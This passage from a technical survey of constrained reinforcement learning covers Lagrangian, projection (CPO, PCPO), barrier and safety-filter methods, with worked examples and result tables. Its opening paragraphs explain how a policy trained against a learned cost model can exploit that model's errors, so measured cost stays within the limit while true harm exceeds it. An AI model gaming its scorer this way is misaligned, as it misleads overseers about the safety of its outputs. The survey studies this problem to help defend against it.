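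False alarms mostly make the model less helpful, because the multiplier rises to suppress harmless answers. Missed harms are more dangerous, and optimisation makes them more frequent. Li and colleagues give the formula for the best policy at a fixed multiplier λ, assuming every answer's probability can be set freely. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp((reward − λ × measured cost)/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the cost model underestimates the harm of one answer by 0.5, with λ = 1 and β = 0.1. Before rescaling, this error alone makes the answer e⁵, or about 148, times more probable than it would be with a correct score. If λ rises to 2, the factor is about 22,000. Raising the multiplier, the method's normal response to a violation, therefore strengthens the incentive to exploit the cost model's mistakes. A larger β weakens that incentive,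 but also keeps the model closer to its starting point in every other respect.

The average true cost of the trained model's current answers equals their average measured cost plus the average underestimate. A cost model can be accurate on its developers' test data and still be badly wrong on these answers, because training has selected them partly for their low measured costs. The average measured cost then stays within the limit while the average true cost exceeds it.

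There is still little direct evidence of this in constrained language-model training. Pandit and colleagues show that the scorer makes exploitable errors, but they did not track whether a policy found more of them as training went on. Li and colleagues evaluated their final models with the same kind of reward and cost models that had guided the training, so a model that had learned to exploit those scorers would also have done well in the evaluation.

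## Projection methods: correcting each policy update

In the one-parameter example, projection corrects each violation immediately. With a step size of 0.1, a gradient step takes θ from 1 to 1.4, and projection returns it to 1, the nearest permitted value. Starting from θ = 0, the sequence is 0, 0.6, 1, and it stays at 1. No update ends above the limit, whereas with primal-dual updates θ rises to 2.18 before coming back down. The multiplier is still implicit in the correction. Dividing the correction of 0.4 by the step size gives 4, the value the optimality conditions require.

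The limit holds exactly, because the developer knows the safe set and can project onto it with a single comparison. For a neural policy, the safe set is all parameter values that keep the average cost within the limit. Nobody can write that set down, and checking a single point requires running the policy for many episodes. Practical methods therefore measure the cost and its gradient at the current parameters and project onto a local linear estimate of the safe set, which treats its boundary as flat.

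### The CPO update

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind, CPO, which is designed to keep policies close to the limit throughout training. CPO has to predict the effect of a policy change using only episodes from the current policy. To do this, it uses the cost advantage of an action, which is the extra future cost of taking that action once and then following the current policy, compared with following the current policy throughout.

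The difference in expected cost between a new policy and the current one equals the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions over the states it would visit, divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. CPO has no data on those states yet, so it uses the states that the current policy visited. This approximation has the correct gradient at the current parameters, but its error grows as the new policy moves away from the current one.

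Let Δ be the change in the parameters, g the gradient of the expected reward, b the gradient of the expected cost, and c the current cost minus the limit. Each iteration solves

maximise g·Δ subject to c + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ Δ·HΔ ≤ δ.

The first condition is the linear estimate of the safety limit. The second defines the trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the estimates to be usable. The average KL divergence between two policies' action probabilities measures how close they are, and the matrix H describes how fast that divergence grows as the parameters change. Distance between their parameters would be a poor measure, because some parameters hardly affect behaviour while a small change to others changes it greatly.

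When both conditions bind, the solution is

Δ = H⁻¹(g − λb)/ν,

where λ is the multiplier on the safety cost and ν the multiplier on the trust region. If the policy is on the boundary and the reward gradient points outward, λ removes exactly the part of the step that would cross, and the policy moves along the boundary instead. CPO computes λ from scratch at each iteration, so there is no dual lag. Achiam and colleagues saw the difference with a four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower area. Under primal-dual updates, the cost stayed near the limit until the robot learned to run, at around iteration 350, and then spiked.

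### Recovery steps and the line search

The estimated boundary lies at a KL distance of c²/(2 b·H⁻¹b) from the current policy. CPO compares this distance with δ, which gives three cases:

- The policy is within the limit and the boundary lies beyond the trust region. No permitted step can reach it, so CPO ignores the cost and maximises reward.
- The boundary crosses the trust region, and CPO solves the full problem.
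- The policy is over the limit and the boundary is out of reach, so no step meets both conditions. CPO then takes a recovery step, Δ = −√(2δ/(b·H⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b. This lowers the estimated cost as much as the trust region allows, whatever happens to the reward.

CPO then runs a backtracking line search. If the proposed step fails a check against the cost and KL estimates, CPO shortens it and tries again. The check reuses the data already collected instead of running the new policy, so it can catch errors in the linear approximation but can't detect unrepresentative data or a change in the states the new policy will visit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls CPO more mathematically structured than Lagrangian PPO but more complex to implement.

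### What CPO guarantees

Achiam and colleagues prove that if an update satisfies the estimated cost limit and the trust region, before any linear approximation, the new policy's expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy's actions have in any state. The second term is the worst-case violation, which covers the error from using the old policy's states. A small change in actions at each step can lead the agent into different states, and the effect accumulates over the episode.

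With the settings in the CPO experiments, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, the violation term is about 5,600 × ε. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − γ) = 200, and the bound exceeds this maximum once ε passes 0.036. The limits in these experiments were between 0.1 and 10. The theorem shows that smaller trust regions are safer, but its bound is too loose to help a developer estimate how far a policy might exceed the limit. Lengthening the horizon by halving 1 − γ quadruples the violation term for the same ε, and δ would have to shrink sixteenfold to compensate.

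The same theory yields an update that provably satisfies the constraint every time, because it counts the worst-case error against the limit in advance. Achiam and colleagues rejected this update because its steps would be too small in practice. Instead, they obtained a safety margin by adding to the cost the predicted probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. CPO stayed close to the limit for most of training with this addition, and the true cost was somewhat higher without it but still near the limit.

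### PCPO: reward first, then projection

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, went back to the order of the one-parameter example. Their method, PCPO, computes each update in two steps:

1. Take the best reward step that the trust region allows, ignoring the cost: Δ₁ = √(2δ/(g·H⁻¹g)) H⁻¹g.
2. Compute the predicted excess, e = c + b·Δ₁. If e is positive, subtract e M⁻¹b/(b·M⁻¹b), which leads to the nearest point on the estimated boundary.

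The matrix M determines which point counts as nearest. If M is the identity matrix, the projection minimises the distance between parameters, and if M = H, it minimises the approximate KL divergence. Suppose two parameters affect the cost equally, so b = (1, 1), but the second has nine times the weight in the KL divergence. If the predicted excess is 0.2, projection in parameter distance lowers both parameters by 0.1. Projection in KL divergence lowers the first by 0.18 and the second by 0.02, which reaches the same boundary with about a third of the KL divergence.

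In the experiments, projection in parameter distance kept to the limit better, but its reward fluctuated. The KL version improved reward more steadily, but it depends on an estimate of H, and Yang and colleagues warn that a poor estimate can send the correction in a bad direction.

When a policy is exactly on the estimated boundary, CPO and the KL version of PCPO move it in the same direction. CPO's step uses the whole trust region, but PCPO's is shorter because the projection removes part of it. As the policy approaches the constrained optimum, the reward gradient points more directly across the boundary, so the projection cancels nearly all of the step and PCPO slows down. CPO keeps taking full-length steps along its estimate of the boundary unless the line search shortens them. This fits the assessment in *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) that PCPO is more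 stable than CPO but makes it harder to increase reward.

Yang and colleagues reported around 15% more reward and 3.5 times less constraint violation than earlier methods. They tested two robot tasks from the CPO paper and two traffic-control tasks. For every algorithm, they set δ to 0.0001, a hundredth of the value in the CPO paper. Such small steps keep the linear estimates accurate. Violations were still slightly higher in the traffic tasks, which they attribute to complex policies and a non-convex safe set.

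PCPO needs no separate recovery step, because a nearest point on the estimated boundary always exists. But that point may lie well outside the trust region, where the estimate is least reliable. The guarantee is therefore weaker when the current policy exceeds the limit, because δ grows by the KL distance to the boundary and the permitted violation grows with it. For a compliant policy, the guarantee is the same as CPO's.

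### Why the limit fails in practice

Every quantity in these updates is an estimate. Suppose episode costs have a standard deviation of 30 and the algorithm averages 30 episodes. The standard error is then about 5.5, and a policy with a true average cost of 30 would appear to meet a limit of 25 nearly one time in five. If the estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, about half of the updates that aim for the limit will end up over it.

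Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021), in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, isolated the effect of noise with a small artificial problem. An agent moves across a plane for ten steps, and its reward and cost both equal its distance from the origin. CPO's violations increased quickly as the number of samples fell. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that the CPO bound ignores errors in estimating advantages and costs.

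The curvature of the boundary causes errors even with perfect measurements. Suppose the limit in the one-parameter example is θ² ≤ 1 instead of θ ≤ 1. At θ = 0.5, the cost is 0.25 and its slope is 1, so the linear estimate permits any θ up to 1.25, where the true cost is 1.56. The estimate is always too low because this cost curves upward, and the error is the square of the step, here 0.75² = 0.56. A trust region limits the error by limiting the step. If steps can't exceed 0.4, the cost can exceed the limit by at most 0.16. A developer can reduce the violation with smaller steps, which slow training, or set a stricter limit so that the cost stays within the original one despite the error.

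An unsafe starting point also weakens the guarantee. A randomly initialised policy may be far over the limit, and CPO then has to make recovery steps before it can learn the task. Sikchi and colleagues started every constrained method from a safe policy, which they say explains why their CPO results differ from those of Ray and colleagues. They obtained the safe policy by first training on the cost alone. Doing this on a physical robot could cause violations, so they suggest using a simple hand-designed controller there instead. Even with the safe start, CPO's policies were over the limit for much of training on many tasks.

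### Evidence from later tests

In *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization*, Xuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared CPO with their own method, CPPO, and two Lagrangian methods on Safety Gym tasks and the circle tasks from the CPO paper. They report that CPO failed to meet the limit "in all four tasks", although they list five. Either way, CPO failed on at least one circle task, the kind of task on which it had originally done well. CPO also earned the highest reward on two of the tasks, but that means little if it broke the limit to do so. Xuan and colleagues attribute the failures to approximation errors, which is plausible, but they did not test this separately.

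A more basic objection is that the constrained update may contribute little to CPO's safety. Sikchi and colleagues, who include one of CPO's inventors, suspected that the recovery step does most of the work. They built a baseline called BACKTRACK that has no cost limit in its update at all. If the latest policy measures as safe, BACKTRACK maximises reward within the trust region, and if not, it minimises cost. ("Backtracking" here means these cost-reducing updates, and has nothing to do with the line search.)

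With steps of 0.4 in the one-parameter example, this rule gives 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 0.8, 1.2 and so on. Half of the later values exceed the limit of 1, but their average is 1. A smoothed training curve would therefore make the method appear to follow the limit almost perfectly.

The table compares CPO with BACKTRACK on the eight tasks with small wheeled or sliding robots. Each cell gives the share of policies during training that exceeded the limit, followed by the final reward as a fraction of unconstrained PPO's.

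| Task | CPO | BACKTRACK |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 79%, 0.45 | 85%, 0.67 |
| PointGoal2 | 75%, 0.00 | 94%, 0.05 |
| PointPush1 | 14%, 0.38 | 19%, 0.53 |
| PointPush2 | 66%, 0.21 | 77%, 0.41 |
| CarGoal1 | 89%, 0.08 | 79%, 0.50 |
| CarGoal2 | 57%, 0.17 | 84%, 0.16 |
| CarPush1 | 10%, 0.00 | 23%, 0.87 |
| CarPush2 | 49%, 0.40 | 79%, 0.40 |

Sikchi and colleagues conclude that recovery alone is enough to explain CPO's performance. They also found that CPO often made about as many cost-reducing updates as BACKTRACK over the first 400 iterations. The table supports a weaker version of their conclusion. CPO had fewer unsafe policies on seven of the eight tasks, averaging 55% against BACKTRACK's 68%, so the constrained update probably does prevent some violations. But CPO earned less reward on six tasks, and neither method came close to satisfying the constraint throughout training. The results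 average only three runs. On four further tasks with a four-legged robot, both methods were nearly always safe but earned almost no reward.

### What later work has changed

Several researchers have redesigned CPO's recovery step, which ignores the reward. Under CPO, a policy that keeps crossing the boundary alternates between gaining reward and losing it. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) adds the reward gradient to the recovery step so that the policy loses less performance on the way back. Xuan and colleagues reduce cost only in directions that do not lower the estimated reward. If no such direction leads back to the safe set, they choose the direction back that loses the least reward.

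CPPO also keeps recovering until the cost falls below a second, lower threshold, which leaves room for some normal updates before the next violation. CPPO met the cost limit in all five scenarios. When Xuan and colleagues removed the recovery update on one circle task, the reward rose, but the cost rose to 15, well over the limit. This agrees with the BACKTRACK result, which also showed how much these methods depend on recovery.

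Other work has reduced the computation these updates need or made them more flexible. CPPO avoids the matrix H, and *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) builds on PCPO's two steps with first-order updates, which need only gradients. Chow, Nachum and colleagues show in *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control* that CPO without its line search is a special case of a broader method for projecting policy parameters. Their version can also learn from stored experience, and they offer an alternative that projects single actions. Safety still depends on the errors in the learned cost function and the linear approximation being small, so they too include an update that lowers the cost after a violation.

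Tangri and Calliess keep CPO's trust region but replace the limit on the average with a chance constraint. If μ is the mean episode cost, σ its standard deviation and α the permitted share of episodes over the limit d, their method, Canary, requires μ ≤ d and

(1/α − 1)σ² ≤ (d − μ)².

By Cantelli's inequality, any policy that meets this condition exceeds the limit d in at most a fraction α of episodes, whatever the distribution of costs. For α = 5%, the mean must be about 4.4 standard deviations below the limit. With d = 25 and σ = 3, the mean can be at most 11.9. This margin also absorbs some estimation error. μ and σ are easier to estimate than the frequency of rare events because every episode provides information about them. In three test environments, Canary was the only method that reliably kept to the limit on bad episodes. However, the condition leaves fewer policies to choose from,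 which may reduce reward. If no permitted step meets both conditions, Canary takes recovery steps instead, and Tangri and Calliess give no bound on the size of the violation for these steps.

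## Barrier functions: in the training objective and on each action

Projection lets a step cross the limit and then corrects it. A barrier function is meant to prevent the crossing by pushing back harder as the system nears the limit. The name covers two techniques. A log barrier is a term in the training objective that acts on the model's parameters, usually to keep an average cost within its limit, and it has no role after training. A control barrier function restricts each action of a robot or vehicle based on the machine's state, usually through a safety filter that has to keep running while the machine operates.

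### The log barrier in the one-parameter example

For the limit θ ≤ 1, the log barrier adds −μ log(1 − θ) to the loss, where μ is a small positive weight. This term grows without bound as θ approaches 1 from below. The slope of the sum is 2(θ − 3) + μ/(1 − θ), which is zero at θ ≈ 0.975 when μ = 0.1. At that point the barrier term's own slope is 4.05, close to the multiplier of 4. The barrier's slope depends only on the distance to the limit, so the method has no multiplier to learn and no dual lag.

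The disadvantage is that training settles short of the best permitted value, at a loss of 4.099 instead of 4. A smaller μ reduces this bias. The solution is 0.775 for μ = 1, 0.975 for μ = 0.1 and 0.9975 for μ = 0.01. Optimisation theorists call this sequence of solutions the central path. Classical interior-point methods follow it by solving the problem for a large μ first and then lowering μ in stages.

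A smaller μ also makes the barrier steeper near the limit, so gradient descent needs smaller steps. It settles only with a step size below about 0.012 for μ = 0.1, and below about 0.0012 for μ = 0.01. With the step size of 0.1 from the earlier examples, the first step takes θ from 0 to 0.59, and the second takes it to 1.05, past the limit, where the logarithm is undefined. The formula for its slope still gives a number there, but with the opposite sign, so a program that keeps using it pushes θ further out, to 1.65 on the next step.

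A barrier function that rises to infinity at the constraint boundary stops a continuous path, but a finite step can still cross the boundary. Classical algorithms check every step and shorten any that would cross. They can do this because they know the constraint exactly, and they also have to start from a point inside the boundary.

### Log barriers for policies

*IPO* (2019), short for interior-point policy optimization, applies the log barrier to reinforcement learning. It adds (1/t) log(d − C) to the objective that PPO maximises, where C is the average cost and t corresponds to 1/μ. According to its main theorem, the barrier lowers the best attainable objective by at most m/t, where m is the number of constraints. In the one-parameter example, with one constraint and t = 10, the bound is 0.1 and the objective actually falls by 0.099. The theorem applies to the optimum of the barrier objective,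 which neural network training may not reach. A larger t imitates a hard limit more closely but makes the gradients near that limit steeper (*CSPO*, 2026). *IPO* proposes a binary search for a suitable t.

Measurement noise causes more trouble for a log barrier than for a linear penalty. Suppose the limit is 25, the policy's true average cost is 24, and the standard error is 5.5, as in the earlier example with 30 episodes. The measured cost then exceeds 25 about 43% of the time, which leaves the logarithm undefined even though the policy is safe. Noise also matters below the limit, where a reading of 24.9 instead of 24 makes the barrier's gradient ten times as large. The developer has to average over more episodes, keep the average cost well below the limit, or add a separate rule for readings above it.

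Sikchi and colleagues, whose BACKTRACK baseline appeared in the previous section, designed LBPO (Lyapunov barrier policy optimization), a barrier method that avoids the undefined logarithm. LBPO takes the remaining budget, which is the limit minus the current policy's expected cost, and multiplies it by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, to get an allowance ε for each state. In any state, the new policy's action may raise the predicted future cost by at most ε compared with the current policy's action. If the cost predictions are exact, a policy that obeys this rule in every state keeps its total cost within the limit.

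LBPO enforces the rule with the barrier −β log(ε − increase), where β sets its strength. It computes the gradient at the current policy, where the increase is zero, so the logarithm is defined whenever that policy is within the limit. The barrier's gradient there is the cost gradient multiplied by β/ε. LBPO thus behaves like a Lagrangian method whose multiplier depends on the remaining budget. Halving the budget doubles the weight on the cost. This weight rises before the policy reaches the limit, whereas an ordinary multiplier rises only after a violation. However, LBPO bases its whole step on this one gradient, so the barrier does not stop a step that is too long, and only a trust region limits the step's length.

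Despite this, LBPO had far fewer violations than the alternatives in Sikchi and colleagues' tests. On the eight Safety Gym tasks with small wheeled or sliding robots, an average of 6% of its policies during training exceeded the limit, compared with 55% for CPO and 53% for Lagrangian PPO. LBPO earned more reward than CPO on all eight tasks, but less on average than Lagrangian PPO. It averaged 38% of unconstrained PPO's reward, compared with 21% for CPO and 47% for Lagrangian PPO.

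The PointGoal2 task shows why a barrier needs a safe starting policy. Even training on the cost alone did not produce one, so 34% of LBPO's policies were over the limit and its final reward was 3% of unconstrained PPO's.

### Barriers that move with the policy

The bias of a log barrier comes from its fixed position at the limit. Milosevic and colleagues avoid it with C-TRPO, which builds the barrier into the trust region instead of the objective. Let x be the share of the remaining budget that an update would leave unspent, according to the same kind of estimate that CPO uses. C-TRPO adds a multiple of

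x − log x − 1

to the KL divergence between the old and new policies, and requires the sum to stay below a threshold. The added term is 0.19 for an update that spends half of the budget, 1.40 for one that spends 90%, and infinite for one that spends all of it. Every policy in the trust region is therefore safe as far as the estimate goes.

Suppose the threshold lets each update cover up to half the remaining distance to the limit. In the one-parameter example, θ can then go from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, reaching 0.999 after ten updates. The policy can still get as close to the limit as training requires, and the only drawback is that it gets there more slowly. Milosevic and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method converges to the optimal safe policy. In their experiments, C-TRPO achieved competitive rewards with smaller constraint violations than common alternatives.

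The budget is still an estimate, so a policy can end up over the limit. The barrier term then has no value, and C-TRPO needs recovery steps like CPO's. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, replace the infinite barrier with a linear penalty that has a value everywhere. Their method, C3PO, maximises

reward gain − κ max(0, cost increase − wb),

where b is the remaining budget, w is a fraction between 0 and 1, and κ is the penalty weight. An update can spend the share w of the budget without penalty. If the policy is already over the limit, b is negative and C3PO uses b in place of wb, so the penalty applies until the predicted cost is back at the limit.

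C3PO is easy to add to PPO because it changes only the loss. But like any linear penalty, it works only if κ is at least as large as the relevant multiplier, and a poor cost estimate can still lead to a violation.

Milosevic and colleagues give another reason to approach the limit slowly. With a neural policy, the safe set has a curved boundary, and a policy that reaches it early may get stuck at a point that satisfies the constraint but earns little reward. Staying near the central path delays contact with the boundary until the policy has learned more of the task. They report that C3PO performed better and enforced the constraint more tightly than Lagrangian, penalty and trust-region methods. This is evidence that safety during training does not have to reduce the final reward, contrary to a common assumption.

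### Control barrier functions

All of these methods limit an average cost, which is little use for a vehicle that must never hit a wall. A control barrier function (CBF) addresses limits that apply at every moment. The designer chooses a function h of the state so that h ≥ 0 in acceptable states, which form the safe set, and h < 0 in all others. The safe set is forward invariant if every path that starts in it stays in it. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, base their definition of safety on this property.

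The function h is a CBF if, in every state, the system has an action available that satisfies

ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. (The general definition allows any suitable increasing function of h on the right.) The condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. On the boundary, where h = 0, it must not fall at all. If the system obeys the condition at every moment, h never drops below h(0)e^(−αt), which is positive whenever h(0) is.

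A policy trained for reward may propose actions that break this condition. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a filter that finds the nearest action that satisfies it. For a robot whose velocity v the controller can set directly, the filter solves

minimise ½‖v − v_policy‖² subject to ∇h · v ≥ −αh.

This is a quadratic program, meaning that the objective is quadratic and the constraint linear. With only one constraint, it has an explicit solution. If the proposed velocity satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise, the filter adds

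(−αh − ∇h · v_policy) ∇h/‖∇h‖²,

which is just enough to meet the condition exactly. This is projection again, but applied to one action instead of the policy's parameters.

For a vehicle driving toward a wall, h can be its distance from the wall in metres. The distance shrinks at the vehicle's speed v, so ḣ = −v and the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 0.5 per second, the filter permits up to 5 m/s at 10 metres, 2 m/s at 4 metres and 0.5 m/s at 1 metre. At 10 metres, it reduces a proposed 8 m/s to 5 m/s but leaves a proposed 3 m/s unchanged. If the vehicle starts 10 metres away and the policy always proposes a speed above the limit, the vehicle is about 3.7 metres from the wall after 2 seconds and 0.07 metres after 10, but it never reaches the wall.

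This calculation assumes that the filter corrects the speed continuously. A computer corrects it at intervals, and if the speed stays constant for Δt seconds, the distance is multiplied by 1 − αΔt at each update. With an interval of 0.1 seconds, this factor is 0.95 and the vehicle is safe. With an interval of 3 seconds, the vehicle would drive 15 metres at the permitted 5 m/s and hit the wall. Yang and colleagues prove a corresponding bound for general barriers, with an error term that shrinks with the interval. They consider intervals of up to 0.01 seconds small enough in typical robot simulations.

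### What the guarantee rests on

The vehicle above can change its speed instantly, but a real vehicle cannot. Suppose instead that its brakes can slow it by at most 4 m/s per second. At 8 m/s it needs 8 metres to stop, so if it is 5 metres from the wall, h is positive but a crash is already certain. The filter limits the speed to 2.5 m/s, but the brakes cannot slow the vehicle that quickly. The distance alone is therefore not a valid CBF for this vehicle, because some states in the supposed safe set have no safe action.

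A valid choice is the distance minus the stopping distance, h = distance − v²/8. Full braking keeps this h constant, so the vehicle always has an action that satisfies the condition. At 10 metres and 8 m/s, h is 2, and with α = 0.5 the filter immediately requires braking of at least 3.5 m/s². A designer can derive such a function by hand for a simple vehicle, but this is much harder for a robot with dozens of joints and limits on every motor.

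The model of the system also has to be right. If the road is wet and the brakes provide only 3 m/s² of deceleration, the same vehicle needs 10.7 metres to stop and hits the wall, even though h was positive and the filter's calculation was correct.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, encountered this problem with a small drone. They used a predictive safety filter, which has no explicit barrier function. It simulates the drone's path several steps ahead and accepts an action only if a safe path still exists afterwards. The guarantee requires an upper bound on the error of the filter's model. The largest error in their data was 0.127, but they attributed the highest values to outliers and set the bound at 0.052, three standard deviations above the mean. They also softened the constraints so that the filter would always find a solution. During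 training in a noisy simulation of the drone, filtered policies exceeded the limits in 2.7% to 11.9% of steps, compared with 47.7% for an unfiltered policy. The filter greatly reduced violations but did not provide the hard guarantee it has in theory.

When designers cannot write down the barrier, researchers train a neural network to represent it. *FAITH* (2026) does this for high-dimensional robots and states that its safety result does not cover the deployed controller, because the learned filter only approximates the ideal one. A learned barrier can also be wrong in states unlike its training data, and the filter's own corrections can lead the robot into such states. To address this, *Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (2025) trains the barrier to give unfamiliar states lower safety scores, so that the filter steers the robot back to familiar ones.

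Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, accept a weaker guarantee for systems that are random and whose behaviour is unknown in advance. Their barrier B is low in the initial state and high in unsafe states. If it is at most η at the start, at least ν in every unsafe state, and rises by no more than c per step on average, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is at most

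(η + cT)/ν.

With η = 0.1, ν = 10 and c = 0.001, the bound is 11% for 1,000 steps and 51% for 5,000. Such a barrier can therefore justify a short task but gives almost no assurance for a long one. Majumdar and colleagues estimate the average change in B from recorded experience and show that the learned barrier approaches the true one as the data grows.

Kushwaha and Biron list two further open problems for filters that enforce the condition strictly. The quadratic program may have no solution, for example when two constraints conflict or the actuators are too weak. The filter can also cause a deadlock. If an obstacle lies exactly between a robot and its goal, and the policy keeps outputting a command to drive straight ahead, the filter removes the forward motion and the robot stands still, safe but stuck.

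### Training behind a filter

A filter changes unsafe actions before the robot takes them. Unlike the other methods, it leaves the unsafe part of the gradient in place, so the reward can keep pushing the policy toward unsafe proposals. *FAITH* presents this as an advantage, since each update no longer has to balance two competing directions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained and deployed with the same filter on every action can eventually do as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints.

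This result requires the same filter in training and deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots to compete in a game, calls this condition critical for its own method. A policy trained with the filter can learn tactics that avoid unnecessary interventions.

The filter also removes information that the policy could learn from. In the wall example, it turns every proposal above 5 m/s into exactly 5. Proposals of 6 and 60 m/s lead to the same movement and the same reward, so the policy cannot learn that 60 was far more dangerous. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. When actions have more than one dimension, only some of the information is lost. If the vehicle can also move sideways, the filter changes a proposal of 8 m/s forward and 1 m/s sideways to 5 and 1. The sideways speed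 still affects the reward, but the forward speed above 5 m/s does not.

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of including the filter in training. Both use a critic, a network that estimates how much future reward an action will bring. Training uses the slope of this estimate to adjust the policy's actions.

The developer can treat the filter as part of the environment. The critic then evaluates the proposed action, and its correct estimate is flat beyond the boundary, so proposals of 6 m/s and 60 m/s have the same value. A perfectly accurate critic therefore provides no gradient to move the policy back toward the safe set, though the small errors in a real critic can produce a slope that happens to keep the policy learning.

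Alternatively, the developer can make the filter the last layer of the policy. The critic then evaluates only safe actions, and training computes the gradient through the filter. But the filter's output does not change when an unsafe proposal becomes slightly more or less unsafe, so its derivative in that direction is zero, regardless of the critic's accuracy. At a corner of the safe set, where several constraints apply at once, the derivative can be zero in more than one direction.

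The two arrangements have the same optimal performance in theory. Markgraf and colleagues prove that even the individual training updates are identical for algorithms with stochastic policies whose critic evaluates only states, such as A2C (advantage actor-critic). The choice between them matters for algorithms with deterministic policies, such as TD3.

### Remedies for action aliasing

The usual remedy is to penalise corrections. When the filter is part of the environment, the developer subtracts w‖u − u_safe‖² from the reward, where u is the proposed action, u_safe is the filtered action and w is a weight. With w = 1, the penalty in the example is 1 for a proposal of 6 m/s and 9 for a proposal of 8 m/s, so training again favours the smaller excess.

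With the filter in the policy, a penalty on the reward does not restore the missing derivative. Earlier researchers added the squared correction directly to the policy's loss. This pulls each proposal toward the boundary of the safe set but never into its interior, and it ignores later corrections that the action may make necessary. Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic, a second network that predicts the sum of future corrections for each proposed action. It can move the policy into the interior if that avoids later corrections.

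They tested these variants on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point past obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table gives the average total reward with TD3. All values are negative, so closer to zero is better. For each remedy, the table shows the result for the best of four penalty weights.

| Filter and remedy | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Navigation | Building |
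|---|---|---|---|---|
| In environment, none | −11.5 | −49.4 | −34.2 | −16.1 |
| In environment, reward penalty | −13.2 | −42.8 | −32.7 | −18.7 |
| In policy, none | −10.5 | −66.3 | −51.3 | −26.5 |
| In policy, added loss | −8.1 | −49.3 | −26.1 | −13.6 |
| In policy, penalty critic | −7.5 | −44.3 | −31.0 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the filter works better in the environment on all tasks except the pendulum, where the difference is small. This fits the theory, since the zero derivative affects every update, while the critic is flat only if its estimates are accurate. With a remedy, the filter in the policy does as well or better. The comparison slightly favours the remedies, because each had four attempts and the plain versions had one. Putting the filter in the policy also took about 3 to 12 times as much computing time, so the plain environment version remains a sensible default.

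The penalty on the reward again requires choosing a weight. In the building task, raising w to 1 reduced interventions from 17 per episode to none, but the average reward fell from −16.1 to −23.1. The policy became so cautious that it performed worse than one that relied on the filter.

*Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2025) avoids most of the projection. The method first trains a network that maps random numbers one-to-one onto the safe actions, and the policy then chooses among those numbers. Different choices lead to different safe actions, so aliasing largely disappears. The paper reports similar or better reward than earlier methods and, on several benchmarks, less than a tenth of the violations. The mapping is imperfect and occasionally produces unsafe actions, so the method keeps a projection step to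 correct them.

### Removing the filter after training

A policy trained behind a filter may never learn to propose safe actions, because the filter hides the consequences of unsafe ones. In Markgraf and colleagues' quadrotor task, the filter in the environment still had to intervene about 194 times per episode after training without a penalty, and 46 times even with the largest penalty weight. Such a policy is safe only with its filter, which an operator might have to do without if it is too slow or the sensors are too noisy.

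Yang and colleagues tested what happens then by training a simulated robot to reach a goal in a plane with randomly placed obstacles. They trained it with and without the CBF filter, and with and without a penalty for proposing actions that the filter would correct. All versions lost reward for actual collisions. The table shows the share of 1,000 random test environments in which the robot reached its goal.

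| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy that had never had one. The unfiltered policy had collided during training and lost reward for it, while the filtered robot had avoided collisions and so had little opportunity to learn from them.

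Adding the penalty prevented most of this decline, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the combination lets a policy internalise safety. But the penalty seems to account for nearly all of the effect. Training with the penalty alone gave 91.9%, which differs from the result with both by 0.8 percentage points, less than the sampling error for 1,000 tests. The filter made more of a difference when they added random disturbances to the robot's movement during training, with 91.7% for both and 87.6% for the penalty alone. It also prevented violations during training, which the penalty by itself does not. Yang and colleagues then trained a humanoid robot with both and had it avoid obstacles and climb stairs without a filter. These demonstrations show that the approach can work on real hardware, but they don't measure how often it fails.

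Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues ran a similar test with a simulated drone rewarded for following a figure-eight. They set the position limits 5% inside the extent of the figure, so following it perfectly would violate them. With the filter on, none of the trained policies violated a constraint. The next table gives the average total reward, out of a maximum of 250, for policies trained with the filter and different penalties on its corrections.

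| Penalty weight | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

A penalty weight of 1 gave the best result with the filter on, but the policy lost almost all of its performance without it. A developer who tunes the penalty with the filter on could therefore easily choose a policy that depends on it. With a weight of 10 or more, policies kept their average reward without the filter. Every policy broke the constraints once the filter was off, although those with larger penalties did so less often.

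## How the methods compare on the same reinforcement-learning tasks

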